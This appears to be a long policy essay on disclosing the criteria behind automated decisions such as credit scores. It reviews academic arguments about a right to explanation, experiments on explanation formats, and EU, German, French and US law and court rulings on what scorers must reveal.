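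The lender's guesswork adds to the case for disclosing the criteria themselves, at least if the applicant can understand them. When a model combines hundreds of factors in complicated ways, someone has to choose which ones to show her, and she has an interest in who chooses and how.

### Why are these the rules?

Suppose the bank has told the applicant exactly which factors counted against her and what would have changed the result. She can still ask why it penalises people for enquiries from other lenders. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that even a clear description of the rule won't answer her. They separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow how it works, and nonintuitive if people can follow it but can't see why the pattern it relies on should hold. A clearer description helps only with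 inscrutability.

People often overlook the difference because they fill in the missing step by intuition. When Caruana's pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of low risk, anyone who knew a little about asthma could see something was wrong. Selbst and Barocas describe another model that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies largely by whether there was snow in the background. Snow is obviously not part of a wolf, and people can easily guess how the mistake came about.

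But if the pneumonia model had relied on a history of skin cancer, doctors would not have known whether to dismiss the pattern or learn from it. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed in their jobs longer. Even if an employer disclosed that factor and its weight, applicants would still not know whether it was an acceptable way to choose staff.

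Some lawyers would restrict models to factors that make intuitive sense, but Selbst and Barocas reply that intuition can lead people to reject a valid pattern because it is unfamiliar or accept a false one because it fits a story. They want organisations to document how and why they built the model. For a credit score, the record would cover whether the lender set out to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people other lenders overlook. It would also cover the developers' constraints, how these aims and constraints shaped the model, and how the score feeds into the final decision. The lender could publish the record or release it only in response to an event such as a lawsuit.

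Selbst and Barocas see value in counterfactuals but consider them a limited remedy, because advice on getting a better result takes the rules as given and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the people who designed the system to the people it affects. They also report that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell concede that a person contesting a decision will probably need to understand the logic behind it, and that a counterfactual alone won't be enough. The three give only one example of a counterfactual that supports a challenge, and it involves inaccurate or missing data.

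Hildebrandt, an early advocate of access to profiles, also considers justification more important than explanation. In a 2018 article that Selbst and Barocas quote, she accepts that explanations matter but writes that "in the end what counts is whether such decisions can be justified".

Her two positions are compatible, because people need to know a rule before they can demand a justification for it. The legal scholar Pauline Kim makes this point about models that nobody can interpret, arguing that debate over whether they are justified can't begin. The precise complaints that followed the publication of SCHUFA's criteria support this point.

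One weakness of documentation is that the organisation under scrutiny writes it. A bank can truthfully describe a careful process that produced a bad model. To judge the model itself, readers would also need test results, such as error rates for different groups. A regulator or a court could ask for these, but an individual applicant would struggle to use such records to get her loan.

### The case for a right to explanation

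In *The right to explanation*, Vredenburgh defends a right that covers both the rules and the reasons for them. She bases it on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which requires being able to have some say in the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She argues that decisions in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid are fair or legitimate only if people can do these things.

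Disclosing a fact about a decision may not be enough. *The Right to Explanation* describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most rejected applicants don't have that kind of help. If one of them learns only that she was rejected because of her credit score, she is unlikely to know that the employer treats it as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor measure.

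Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the relevant rules and the main reasons in favour of them. A causal explanation describes what generally leads to the outcome the rules are meant to reward, such as the habits that help borrowers repay their loans. A counterfactual explanation describes only what would change the output of a bank's current model, so a borrower who follows it might learn to appear less risky without becoming more likely to repay.

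She would keep costs down by requiring only a high-level description of the rules, which either the decision-maker or a free expert could provide. One of her examples is an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect welfare overpayments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across all fortnights. A seasonal worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. The algorithm would assume that she had earned her average of A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, and it could send her a debt notice by mistake.

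The worker can see the error from a single sentence about the rule, without any account of how the system handled her case. The example therefore supports disclosing the criteria at least as well as it supports a right to reasons. She needs the rule and her payslips, and the government's reasons for the rule would add little to her objection.

Vredenburgh's proposal looks harder to carry out for a complex model. She relies on techniques that approximate an opaque model with simpler rules, which she considers cheap. Rudin's objection applies to these techniques because an approximation must be wrong about some people, possibly including the person asking for an explanation. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, likewise see very little value for lawmakers in explainable AI. They would rather accept the possible loss of accuracy from using an interpretable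 model. Causal explanations also require research into what makes people repay loans, which a lender may never have done because its model needs only correlations.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide what defenders of a right to explanation want, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. For example, a regulator could compare a lender's approval and default rates across groups even when nobody can explain the lender's model. The results might show that the lender treats a whole group badly, but an applicant from that group couldn't tell from them whether she was one of the people affected.

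### What an applicant could do with each

The next table shows what a loan applicant could do with each of four disclosures, assuming the bank does not also give her a copy of her file.

| | Full criteria | Principal reasons | Counterfactual | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals | Factors, weights and cut-off | A few factors that counted against her | A change that would have led to approval | Why the bank uses these criteria |
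| Hides | Why the bank chose them | Weights, other factors and the comparison behind the list | Factors it doesn't mention, perhaps including fixed traits | Often, how the criteria applied to her |
| Correct an error | Only once she sees her file | If a listed reason looks wrong to her | If it quotes a wrong fact, such as her income | Rarely |
| Improve her result | Yes, if she can read the model | Sometimes, but she may not know how far to go | Yes, if the change is feasible and the model stays the same | Rarely |
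| Object to the rule | Yes, though without the bank's reasons | In part | Seldom, as she sees little of the rule | Yes, if it also states the rule |
| Detect discrimination | If the model uses a trait openly, but she may miss proxies | Seldom | If changing the trait alone changes her result | If it includes results for different groups |

The full criteria are useful for more purposes than any of the other three, if she can read them and also gets her file. A justification helps her most in objecting to the rule and hardly at all in getting a loan by the summer. None of the four reliably lets one person detect discrimination, since that usually requires comparing many people. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests weighing the disclosure of each type of information separately for each recipient, and the differences between the rows are a good reason to do so.

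### How people react to different formats

The arguments so far concern what people could in principle do with a disclosure. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested how people respond to four styles of explanation. Two describe the model's criteria and two describe its training data, so the experiments also roughly compare the two kinds of disclosure.

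| Style | What the person learns | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence-based | How strongly each factor counted for or against her | Criteria |
| Sensitivity-based | How far each factor would have had to differ to change the result | Criteria, as a counterfactual |
| Case-based | What happened to the most similar person in the training data | Training data |
| Demographic | How often people of her age, sex or occupation get each result | Training data |

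In one hypothetical case, an insurer denies Sarah, a 35-year-old driver, its cheapest price. The case-based explanation describes Claire, a past customer with a similar age, mileage and driving record, who had an accident the following year.

First, 19 people in a small British city each talked through 15 such cases, about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Every case ended badly for the person concerned. Some participants objected to any judgment based on other people's records. "This is just simply reducing a human being to a percentage," one said. Another, responding to a case-based explanation, pointed out that one person's poor performance did not mean a similar person would also perform badly.

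Participants found explanations of the criteria more useful. One approved of a loan refusal that included how much more income, or how much smaller a loan, would have been enough. Another, who saw an influence-based explanation, thought the deduction for existing debts was disproportionate, an objection that requires some idea of the weight given to them. By contrast, a participant who read that 1.5% of women had had their accounts frozen said there was nothing you could do with that information.

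Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In the larger one, they divided 325 people into five groups of 65. Four groups each saw one style of explanation, and the fifth saw none. Everyone rated 12 cases on points such as whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style generally made no significant difference, apart from some effects on ratings of the process and the factors. In the other experiment, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same loan or insurance case, and they rated case-based explanations consistently lower than sensitivity-based ones.

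A rejected applicant usually gets one letter from one lender, so the larger experiment is closer to her situation. That experiment suggests she may care less about the format than about which facts the lender used. The case-based style also puts disclosing training data at a disadvantage, because a story about one similar customer tells people much less than the descriptions of whole datasets that Anik and Bunt's participants found useful.

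*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used the same four styles but generated the explanations from a real model, a simple formula trained on records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. One version was trained on the raw data and gave weight to race. Adjusting the data before training the other version reduced the weight on being African American from 0.177 to −0.036, where 0 would mean no effect.

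In the study, 160 online workers each saw one version of the model and one style of explanation. They rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the raw-data model's prediction.

The workers rated predictions in these cases as less fair than the others, and they rated the adjusted model as fairer than the raw one. The gap in ratings between these cases and the others was larger with sensitivity-based explanations than with influence-based ones (p = 0.02). A sensitivity-based explanation might state that if a defendant named Nolan had been white, the software would have predicted that he was unlikely to reoffend. Such statements lowered the ratings mainly among workers who already considered it unfair to use race. About a third of the workers thought using race was fair or had no strong view.

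The sensitivity-based explanations could reveal the use of race because the program tested every factor, including race. A lender that wanted to give only practical advice would leave race out, so the warning that counterfactuals can conceal fixed traits still applies. Race alone reversed the prediction in only 23 of roughly 1,000 cases, but Dodge and colleagues deliberately showed workers more of these cases, so the workers' ratings don't reflect how rare they were. With sensitivity-based explanations, only those 23 defendants would have learned that the model used race. The influence-based explanations displayed the model's weights as rows of plus and minus signs, which were the same for everyone, so every defendant could have seen that race was a factor.

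Both experiments measured how fair a decision about a stranger seemed to people, and a persuasive explanation can make an unfair decision seem fair. Neither experiment measured whether people could use an explanation to find a mistake.

### Can people get too much detail?

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec studied students whose own grades were at stake. They were taking an online course in which students graded one another's essays, and software adjusted the grades to allow for harsh and lenient markers. He randomly assigned 103 students to three groups. One group saw only the final grade, another also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and the third saw the explanation, the original peer grades and how the software had adjusted them. All the students then answered questions that measured their trust in the system on a scale from 0 to 6.

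| Student's grade | Final grade only | With explanation | With explanation and original grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| About as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed students, an explanation raised trust, but the extra detail removed the gain. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for neither too little transparency nor too much. However, the groups were small, so a few unusual students could have shifted the averages.

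It is also unclear how much students learned from the explanation. It mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few students can have understood. They may have trusted the system more because they were reassured to read that someone had corrected for unfair markers. The students who saw the original grades reported understanding the system less well than those who got only the explanation, so confusion may have lowered their trust. Another possible cause is that a student who sees that her peers gave her very different marks has a reason to question her grade. Her loss of trust should not then count as a failure of transparency.

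*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) looked at what people in medicine and teaching want to know when they use AI at work. Much of what they wanted would not appear in any list of factors, such as what would happen after they gave feedback or requested help, and what other decision-makers were doing. One medical participant wanted the price of medicines shown beside the AI's output, to judge whether patients could afford the treatment. A refused applicant has at least as much reason to ask who will read her appeal and what will happen to it, though patients and pupils might give different answers from the professionals in the study.

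An explanation that helps a person appeal a decision may do nothing for the official who hears the appeal. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues studied interviews in which AI assessed the candidates. Transparency brought the candidates' stress closer to what they would feel with a human assessor. But the people evaluating them relied too much on the AI's scores and too little on their own judgment, even though the scores did not distinguish honest candidates from deceptive ones.

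Disclosing a score on its own can also change the behaviour of the person scored. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, showed people algorithmic scores that were fundamentally wrong, and found that their behaviour moved towards what the scores had predicted. Someone who can also see the factors behind a score has a chance of noticing that it is wrong before it influences her behaviour.

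## What does the law require organisations to reveal?

Laws on automated decisions differ in what they let affected people see. France and Germany require some organisations to disclose their decision criteria and how much each one counts. American credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, requires a general account of a system's logic, and courts have disagreed about how detailed that account must be.

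### Meaningful information about the logic

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal effects on a person or affect her about as seriously. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with her, if she has explicitly agreed or if a law allows them. In the first two cases she can give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15 also gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

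Lawyers soon disagreed about whether the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision entitles people to an explanation of their own result. The GDPR mentions such an explanation only in recital 71, which is part of its non-binding preamble. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that people could demand a general description of how a system works, but not the reasons for a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since taken a view close to theirs.

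The Court had to decide who owes an explanation before it dealt with what one must contain. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

The CJEU (2023) rejected that argument in case C-634/21, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank, rather than SCHUFA, would then have to explain the score's logic to the woman, but it couldn't, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA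 calculates its scores.

The next case began with a phone contract for €10 a month. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, describes how an Austrian phone company turned a customer away after the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit standing as insufficient. The information the firm later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. A court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose at a minimum. He listed:

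- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the formula behind the score;
- the value the firm had given her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

This amounts to a points table with the customer's points marked on it. The expert also wanted a list of scores the firm calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored the customer, so that she could check whether the firm's account was true.

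The CJEU did not go that far in its February 2025 decision in the case, C-203/22. It recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The system's complexity does not excuse the firm from this duty. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either.

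The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed, but the CJEU offered it only as one possibility and did not say who chooses which change to mention.

The CJEU held that disclosing a complex formula is not enough on its own, but it did not say that organisations never have to disclose one. Its objection also depends on the formula being complex. A customer would learn nothing from the settings of a neural network, but SCHUFA's new points table is also a formula, and people can add up their points by hand.

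The words "actually applied" may matter more to her than the format. Dun & Bradstreet said it had calculated the favourable result by giving equal weight to all her data. The CJEU held that the firm has to explain the difference if the score behind the refusal was calculated differently. The explanation therefore has to be faithful, so a plausible account of how credit scores generally work would fall short if it did not match what happened in her case.

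Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a company's secrets, and the CJEU ruled this out. A company that claims a trade secret must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. She must be given some information, but she may never see the weights, because a judge could examine them and decide that a summary is enough. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert had asked for.

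### Two German courts, two readings

In April 2025 a regional court in Bavaria turned the CJEU's suggestion into a precise order. The case, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), concerned a woman who had applied to several banks for loans of around €2,500 to €3,000. She told the court that she felt like a leper after they all refused her, mostly without giving reasons.

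The court ordered the credit bureau to list the scores it had sent to these companies and the data used to calculate each one. The bureau also had to state what her score would have been without each item of data, which shows the item's influence on her score rather than its weight in the formula.

Leaving out one item at a time can mislead when items overlap. Suppose a bureau deducts 20 points for having at least one missed payment, and someone has two. Removing just one doesn't change the score, so both look harmless. To avoid this problem, the court requires the bureau to group similar items that make no difference individually and give the score without the whole group.

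The order does not solve the problem for items of different kinds. If the bureau takes 20 points off only when someone has both a missed payment and a short credit history, removing either one would raise her score by 20 points, so she might wrongly think she could gain 40 by removing both. The figures also don't answer every practical question. For example, her score without a credit card differs from her score if she keeps the card for another five years. Even so, each figure has a definite meaning she can understand, unlike most feature attributions.

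LG Bayreuth thought a list like this would help her avoid whatever counted against her, while a mathematical derivation would be useless to her and valuable to the bureau's rivals. It did not believe anyone could rebuild the scoring system from the list. It thought the bureau's market position probably depended less on its software than on the many companies that supply it with data. The bureau itself had announced that it wanted to provide similar information in future cases.

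The court also awarded the woman €3,000 for the powerlessness she had felt at not knowing which of her data counted for or against her, or how she should behave. It accepted that the banks might well have refused her even if the bureau had followed the rules.

Two months later, a higher court in the same state took nearly the opposite view. In OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the judges gave notice that they intended to dismiss a man's appeal. A bureau had told banks that he had a 1.93% or 3.92% probability of meeting his obligations, depending on the score.

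The judges found that he had not proved that any bank relied mainly on his score. The bureau had also passed on the underlying facts: two serious payment disruptions and an entry in the public register of debtors. Either would normally give a bank reason to refuse credit. A bank also has to consider an applicant's income and savings, which the bureau knows nothing about.

The judges added that he would have no right to the formula even if a score had been decisive. The bureau had told him which data it held and roughly how it assessed them, for example that it rated his past payment disruptions as an above-average risk and his use of credit as a well below-average one. The judges considered this enough. They cited a Stuttgart appeal court's ruling that a bureau must tell people the principle behind its calculation but not the formula, and similar decisions from Munich.

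One of their arguments is weak. They wrote that the man could not check his score even with the formula, because he still would not know exactly which data the bureau had entered. But they also held that he was entitled to know his data, and he could check the score if he had both the data and the formula, as Leenes argued. When OLG Nürnberg weighed the bureau's secrecy against the man's interest in the formula, it did not mention having examined the formula, although the CJEU had held that a court should receive the information before weighing those interests.

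The two courts differed most about who must prove that a score was decisive. The Bayreuth court presumed that companies rely on a score they pay for, unless the bureau can show otherwise. It thought it would be very unusual for a bank that handles small loans in bulk to have an employee reconsider a refusal. The Nuremberg court put the burden of proof on the applicant and did not expect the bureau to help, because the bureau knows no more than she does about how its customers decide.

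Under their approach, a refused applicant needs the bank's reasons to prove that the score decided her case, and only then does the bureau have to explain the score. If the bank refuses her without giving reasons, she may get neither the reasons nor the explanation. After the Federal Court of Justice's ruling of October 2026, someone who wants to understand her score before applying for a mortgage can also expect less from the GDPR than someone a bank has already refused.

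### Germany's new rule on criteria and weights

Germany now has a more specific rule, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act. It applies to organisations that calculate the probability of a person's future behaviour in order to decide on a contract with her, and to credit bureaus that estimate whether she can and will pay. Under the text in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), such an organisation must tell her on request:

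1. which of her data and which criteria it used;
2. the weighting of the categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria relative to one another, that influence the score most;
3. how informative her particular score is;
4. which scores it has produced about her and who received them.

The organisation must normally answer within a month, in clear and simple language, and keep the necessary information for a year. The person scored can also contest a decision the organisation based on the score, give her point of view and have a human decide. The section took effect on 20 November 2026, the date the legal affairs committee proposed in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026).

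This comes closer than the GDPR to what Koops and Leenes wanted, but an organisation has to disclose only the most important weights. Commenting on an earlier draft in *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich verankern*, the consumer federation vzbv asked for the law to define "criteria" and "categories" and to require disclosure of the five most important weights. The enacted section neither defines these terms nor sets the number of weights to disclose. A bureau could try to comply by disclosing a few broad categories, such as "payment history" and "credit use", with a percentage for each. An applicant would learn roughly what counts, but could not calculate her score.

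The duty to explain how informative a score is goes further than the Bayreuth court's ruling, which refused the woman this information. The court wrote that "a probability value is a probability value" and that the bureau's customers had to decide what to make of it. The committee suggests that organisations could give a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who default from people who don't. It ranges from 0 for a score that does no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one.

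A Gini coefficient measures how well the model performs over many people, which is important information that an applicant can't get from a list of weights. But it can't show how far to trust her own score, and few people will know what 0.6 means. The committee's other suggestion, that organisations compare her score with those of other parts of the population, would probably help her more. SCHUFA's published points table does not make this comparison.

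Section 37a may also remove the problem of proof, because its wording does not require a person to show that a bank relied on the score before asking about it. The section covers more than the standard score, so someone could use it to ask about the separate mortgage score that SCHUFA sells. A bureau might object that because the section creates an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies only to scores that count as decisions under that article, and courts will have to settle this.

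It's also uncertain who must comply. Read literally, the section covers a bank that calculates its own scores, and perhaps an employer whose software predicts how long a job applicant would stay. But the Bundestag committee estimated that it would affect only about a dozen companies, so the committee probably had credit bureaus in mind. The committee expected people to contest about 20,000 scores a year and allowed 15 minutes of staff time for each, which is little time to consider objections and reply.

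The section requires organisations to disclose the criteria and limits which ones they may use. Organisations may not use age, sex, name, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or address data in these scores. They must also be able to prove that the data they use are statistically relevant. The old law allowed address data as long as the score did not depend on them alone, but the committee considered the risk of discrimination too high.

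SCHUFA's points table, published in March 2026, gives more points for a long stay at one address, and it is debatable whether this counts as address data. Without the table, outsiders would have had little reason to raise the question. Consumer associations can sue over violations of section 37a, so an applicant who notices a forbidden factor does not have to sue alone.

The same statute gives borrowers new rights against the lender. If a lender rejects a consumer loan application because of information from a bureau, it must promptly tell the applicant what information it received, which database it came from and which categories of data it considered. It must also tell her if it used automated processing to check her creditworthiness. For most ordinary consumer loans, she can then ask for a clear explanation of that check and have a person review it. These rules implement an EU directive,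 so borrowers in other member states should have similar rights. The lender's letter might also give a rejected applicant the evidence to show that a score was decisive.

### Parameters and weights in French public decisions

France has required public bodies to disclose weights since 2017, as part of a reform to open up government data. When a public body uses an algorithm to make a decision about an individual, it must tell her so. If she asks, it must explain in an intelligible form:

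- how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- which data it processed and where they came from;
- its parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, as applied to her situation;
- the operations it carried out.

The phrase "as applied to her situation" makes this duty unusually useful. A family that did not get a nursery place, for example, could ask how many points the town gave it for each criterion, not just how many were available. The duty also applies when an official makes the final decision with the algorithm's help, so a public body can't avoid it by having someone approve the result.

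In 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that an authority that lets an algorithm decide alone must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The Council therefore barred authorities from leaving such decisions to algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval. An authority could still train a complex model and then leave it unchanged, but it would have to be able to explain how the model handled each case. The ruling is thus less strict than Rudin's position, which is that serious decisions should use only readable models.

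The duty does not cover secrets protected by law, including those concerning public security. If the municipality that refused Koops's restaurant owner had been French, it might have relied on the public security exception. Parliament also made an exception for universities that use algorithms to help rank applicants on Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. They can keep the algorithms confidential to protect the deliberations of their selection panels, but a rejected applicant can ask for the criteria the university used and the academic reasons for its decision.

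In 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted this exception, provided that each university publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it used algorithms. One of the French systems that affects the most people is therefore still exempt from the duty to disclose weights. The duty also does not apply to private lenders, insurers or employers.

### The main reasons for a refusal

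In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long required a lender that refuses an application either to state its specific reasons or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to name the principal factors behind the refusal, and the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score does not count as a reason.

The reasons a lender discloses must be factors it actually considered, and it may not leave out a principal one. The official commentary on the regulation gives the example of a loan refused because of the age of a car. The lender has to disclose that reason even if the applicant can't see what the car's age has to do with repaying a loan. Selbst and Barocas would call such a reason nonintuitive. The act does not require the lender to justify it.

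The lender also does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without saying that she has not lived at her address long enough. She receives no weights or cut-off, and according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. Lenders can also choose between comparison groups, which can change the main reasons they give, as the earlier loan example showed.

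If a lender uses a credit score in refusing an applicant, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell her the score, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered hers. She can also get a free copy of her credit report and dispute any errors. The lender must still give its own reasons, because it may have refused her for something that wasn't in the score, such as a low income. The lender's reasons and the score's key factors can therefore differ even when both are accurate.

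These laws apply whether a person or a machine made the decision, so applicants avoid the European argument about whether software made it alone. In a 2022 guidance circular, the CFPB confirmed that lenders owe specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. A lender can't use as a defence that its model is too opaque for it to identify the reasons. The CFPB also warned that methods for explaining a finished model only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy. Krishna and colleagues' results suggest that this check will often be hard.

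A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the CFPB's sample form, which contains a checklist of common reasons. Lenders must not tick the nearest box if it does not reflect the real reason. If a lender reduces someone's credit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to mention the type of business. Under this standard, CompuCredit would have had to tell customers that it penalised them for marriage counselling.

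In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue guidance only where necessary. Lenders therefore have less reason to rely on its circulars to predict how it will enforce the law. But a circular only interprets the law, so withdrawing one does not change what the law requires of lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and neither makes an exception for complex models. Applicants who are refused can also sue under the act themselves.

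### When a person also takes part

Human review may also leave European applicants without a right to an explanation of the software's logic, for example when a bank officer looks at the score before refusing them. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that software makes alone. The Higher Regional Court of Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) held that the article does not apply if a person makes the final decision and has real freedom to depart from the software's result, even if in practice that person only picks out results that look implausible.

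Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system, including those used in hiring, public benefits and credit scoring. If a decision seriously affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation to explain the role the AI played and "the main elements of the decision". The article does not mention weights. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

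It's unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. An amending regulation postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay concerns sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

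Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, which is not named in the delay, so an applicant could argue that the article has applied since August 2026 as originally planned. A bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk apply, and that those rules are in the postponed part. The bank's argument seems stronger, and few applicants are likely to go to court over it before the end of 2027.

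California's regulations on automated decision-making are narrower than the AI Act. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, health care and lending. A business can avoid the regulations if a person who understands the output reviews it and has the authority to change the decision.

Where the regulations apply, a business must explain the system's logic to anyone who asks, in enough detail for them to understand how the system processed their data and produced its output about them. The business must also explain how it used that output in the decision. It can choose whether to include the parameters behind the output, and it may leave out trade secrets. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The exemptions in the state's privacy law also apply, and they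 cover most of the data that banks collect under federal financial privacy rules.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covered decisions in which AI was only a substantial factor. It would have required companies to state the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, how much the system had contributed to it, and the type and source of the data. After businesses objected to the law as a whole, legislators delayed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, a company must describe in plain language an unfavourable decision and the technology's role in it. People can also ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision.

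### Duties by what they disclose

The table sorts these duties by what a person can learn from them. It includes the laws on training data and inferences for comparison. None of the duties expressly requires a lender to reveal its cut-off, but a lender may reveal it indirectly by explaining how a change in someone's data would have changed the result.

| What the person can learn | Law | Who must disclose it | Main limit | Position in December 2026 |
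|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and the most important weights | Germany, section 37a | Organisations that score people for contracts; credit bureaus | No fixed number of weights | In force since 20 November 2026 |
| Parameters and weights applied to her case | France, rules on public algorithms | Public bodies | Protected secrets; university admissions | In force |
| Principal reasons for a refusal | US, Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | No weights; need not explain how a factor counted | In force |
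| Credit score and its key factors | US, Fair Credit Reporting Act | Lenders and others who use the score against her | Four or five factors | In force |
| The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | EU, AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations using high-risk AI | Only certain serious decisions | Probably not usable before 2 December 2027 |
| The technology's role in an unfavourable decision | Colorado, 2026 law | Companies using it for important decisions | A description, not weights | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
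| The logic, and how it led to her result | EU, GDPR, Article 15 | Organisations whose software decides alone; bureaus whose score is decisive | Courts may protect trade secrets | In force |
| The logic, and how the business used the output | California, automated decision rules | Businesses whose software replaces human judgment | Trade secrets; most bank data | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
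| Inferences a business holds about her | California, consumer privacy law | Businesses | Not how the business drew them | In force |
| Summary of training data | California, AB 2013; EU, AI Act | Developers of generative or general-purpose AI | Not ordinary credit-scoring models | In force |

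## Do gaming and trade secrets justify keeping the criteria secret?

Organisations that refuse to publish their criteria usually cite gaming or trade secrecy. If loan applicants know what raises a score, some will raise theirs without becoming more likely to repay, and the score will predict less well. The lender then has to charge more or check more, which also hurts reliable borrowers. Trade secrecy matters, they argue, because a company loses the advantage of years spent developing a model if a rival can copy it for nothing, and companies that expect this will invest less in better models.

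The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg write in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that New York City's school officials have cited both gaming and trade secrets to avoid telling parents how the admissions lottery works. A child's chance of getting into a school depends on priority rules and a random number. Parents can't game a random number, so the risk of gaming doesn't justify keeping that part secret.

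### When can people game a score?

Suppose a lender penalises people for using too much of their available credit. A woman who owes €2,000 on a card with a €4,000 limit is using half of it. If she pays off €1,000, she will be using a quarter and will be a better risk because she owes less. If she instead persuades her bank to raise the limit to €8,000, she will also be using a quarter, but the improvement will be cosmetic because she will still owe €2,000.

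Even a cosmetic change is not always gaming. If she would have repaid the loan anyway, the higher limit merely corrects the lender's mistake in refusing her. Cofone and Strandburg reserve the word "gaming" for changes that get people results they don't deserve. They argue that a disclosure seriously increases this risk only if four conditions hold:

1. the factor is an imperfect stand-in for what the organisation wants to know;
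2. people can change it enough to improve their result;
3. the change costs them less than they gain;
4. the change does not make them better qualified.

Few factors meet all four conditions. Applicants can't change their age or undo a conviction, and an applicant who starts paying her bills on time becomes a better risk. The credit limit is an exception, at least for people who would not repay. Gaming therefore justifies secrecy only for factors that are easy to change and don't cause the outcome, which are also the factors a lender would find hardest to justify to an applicant. The lender could keep those few secret and publish the rest.

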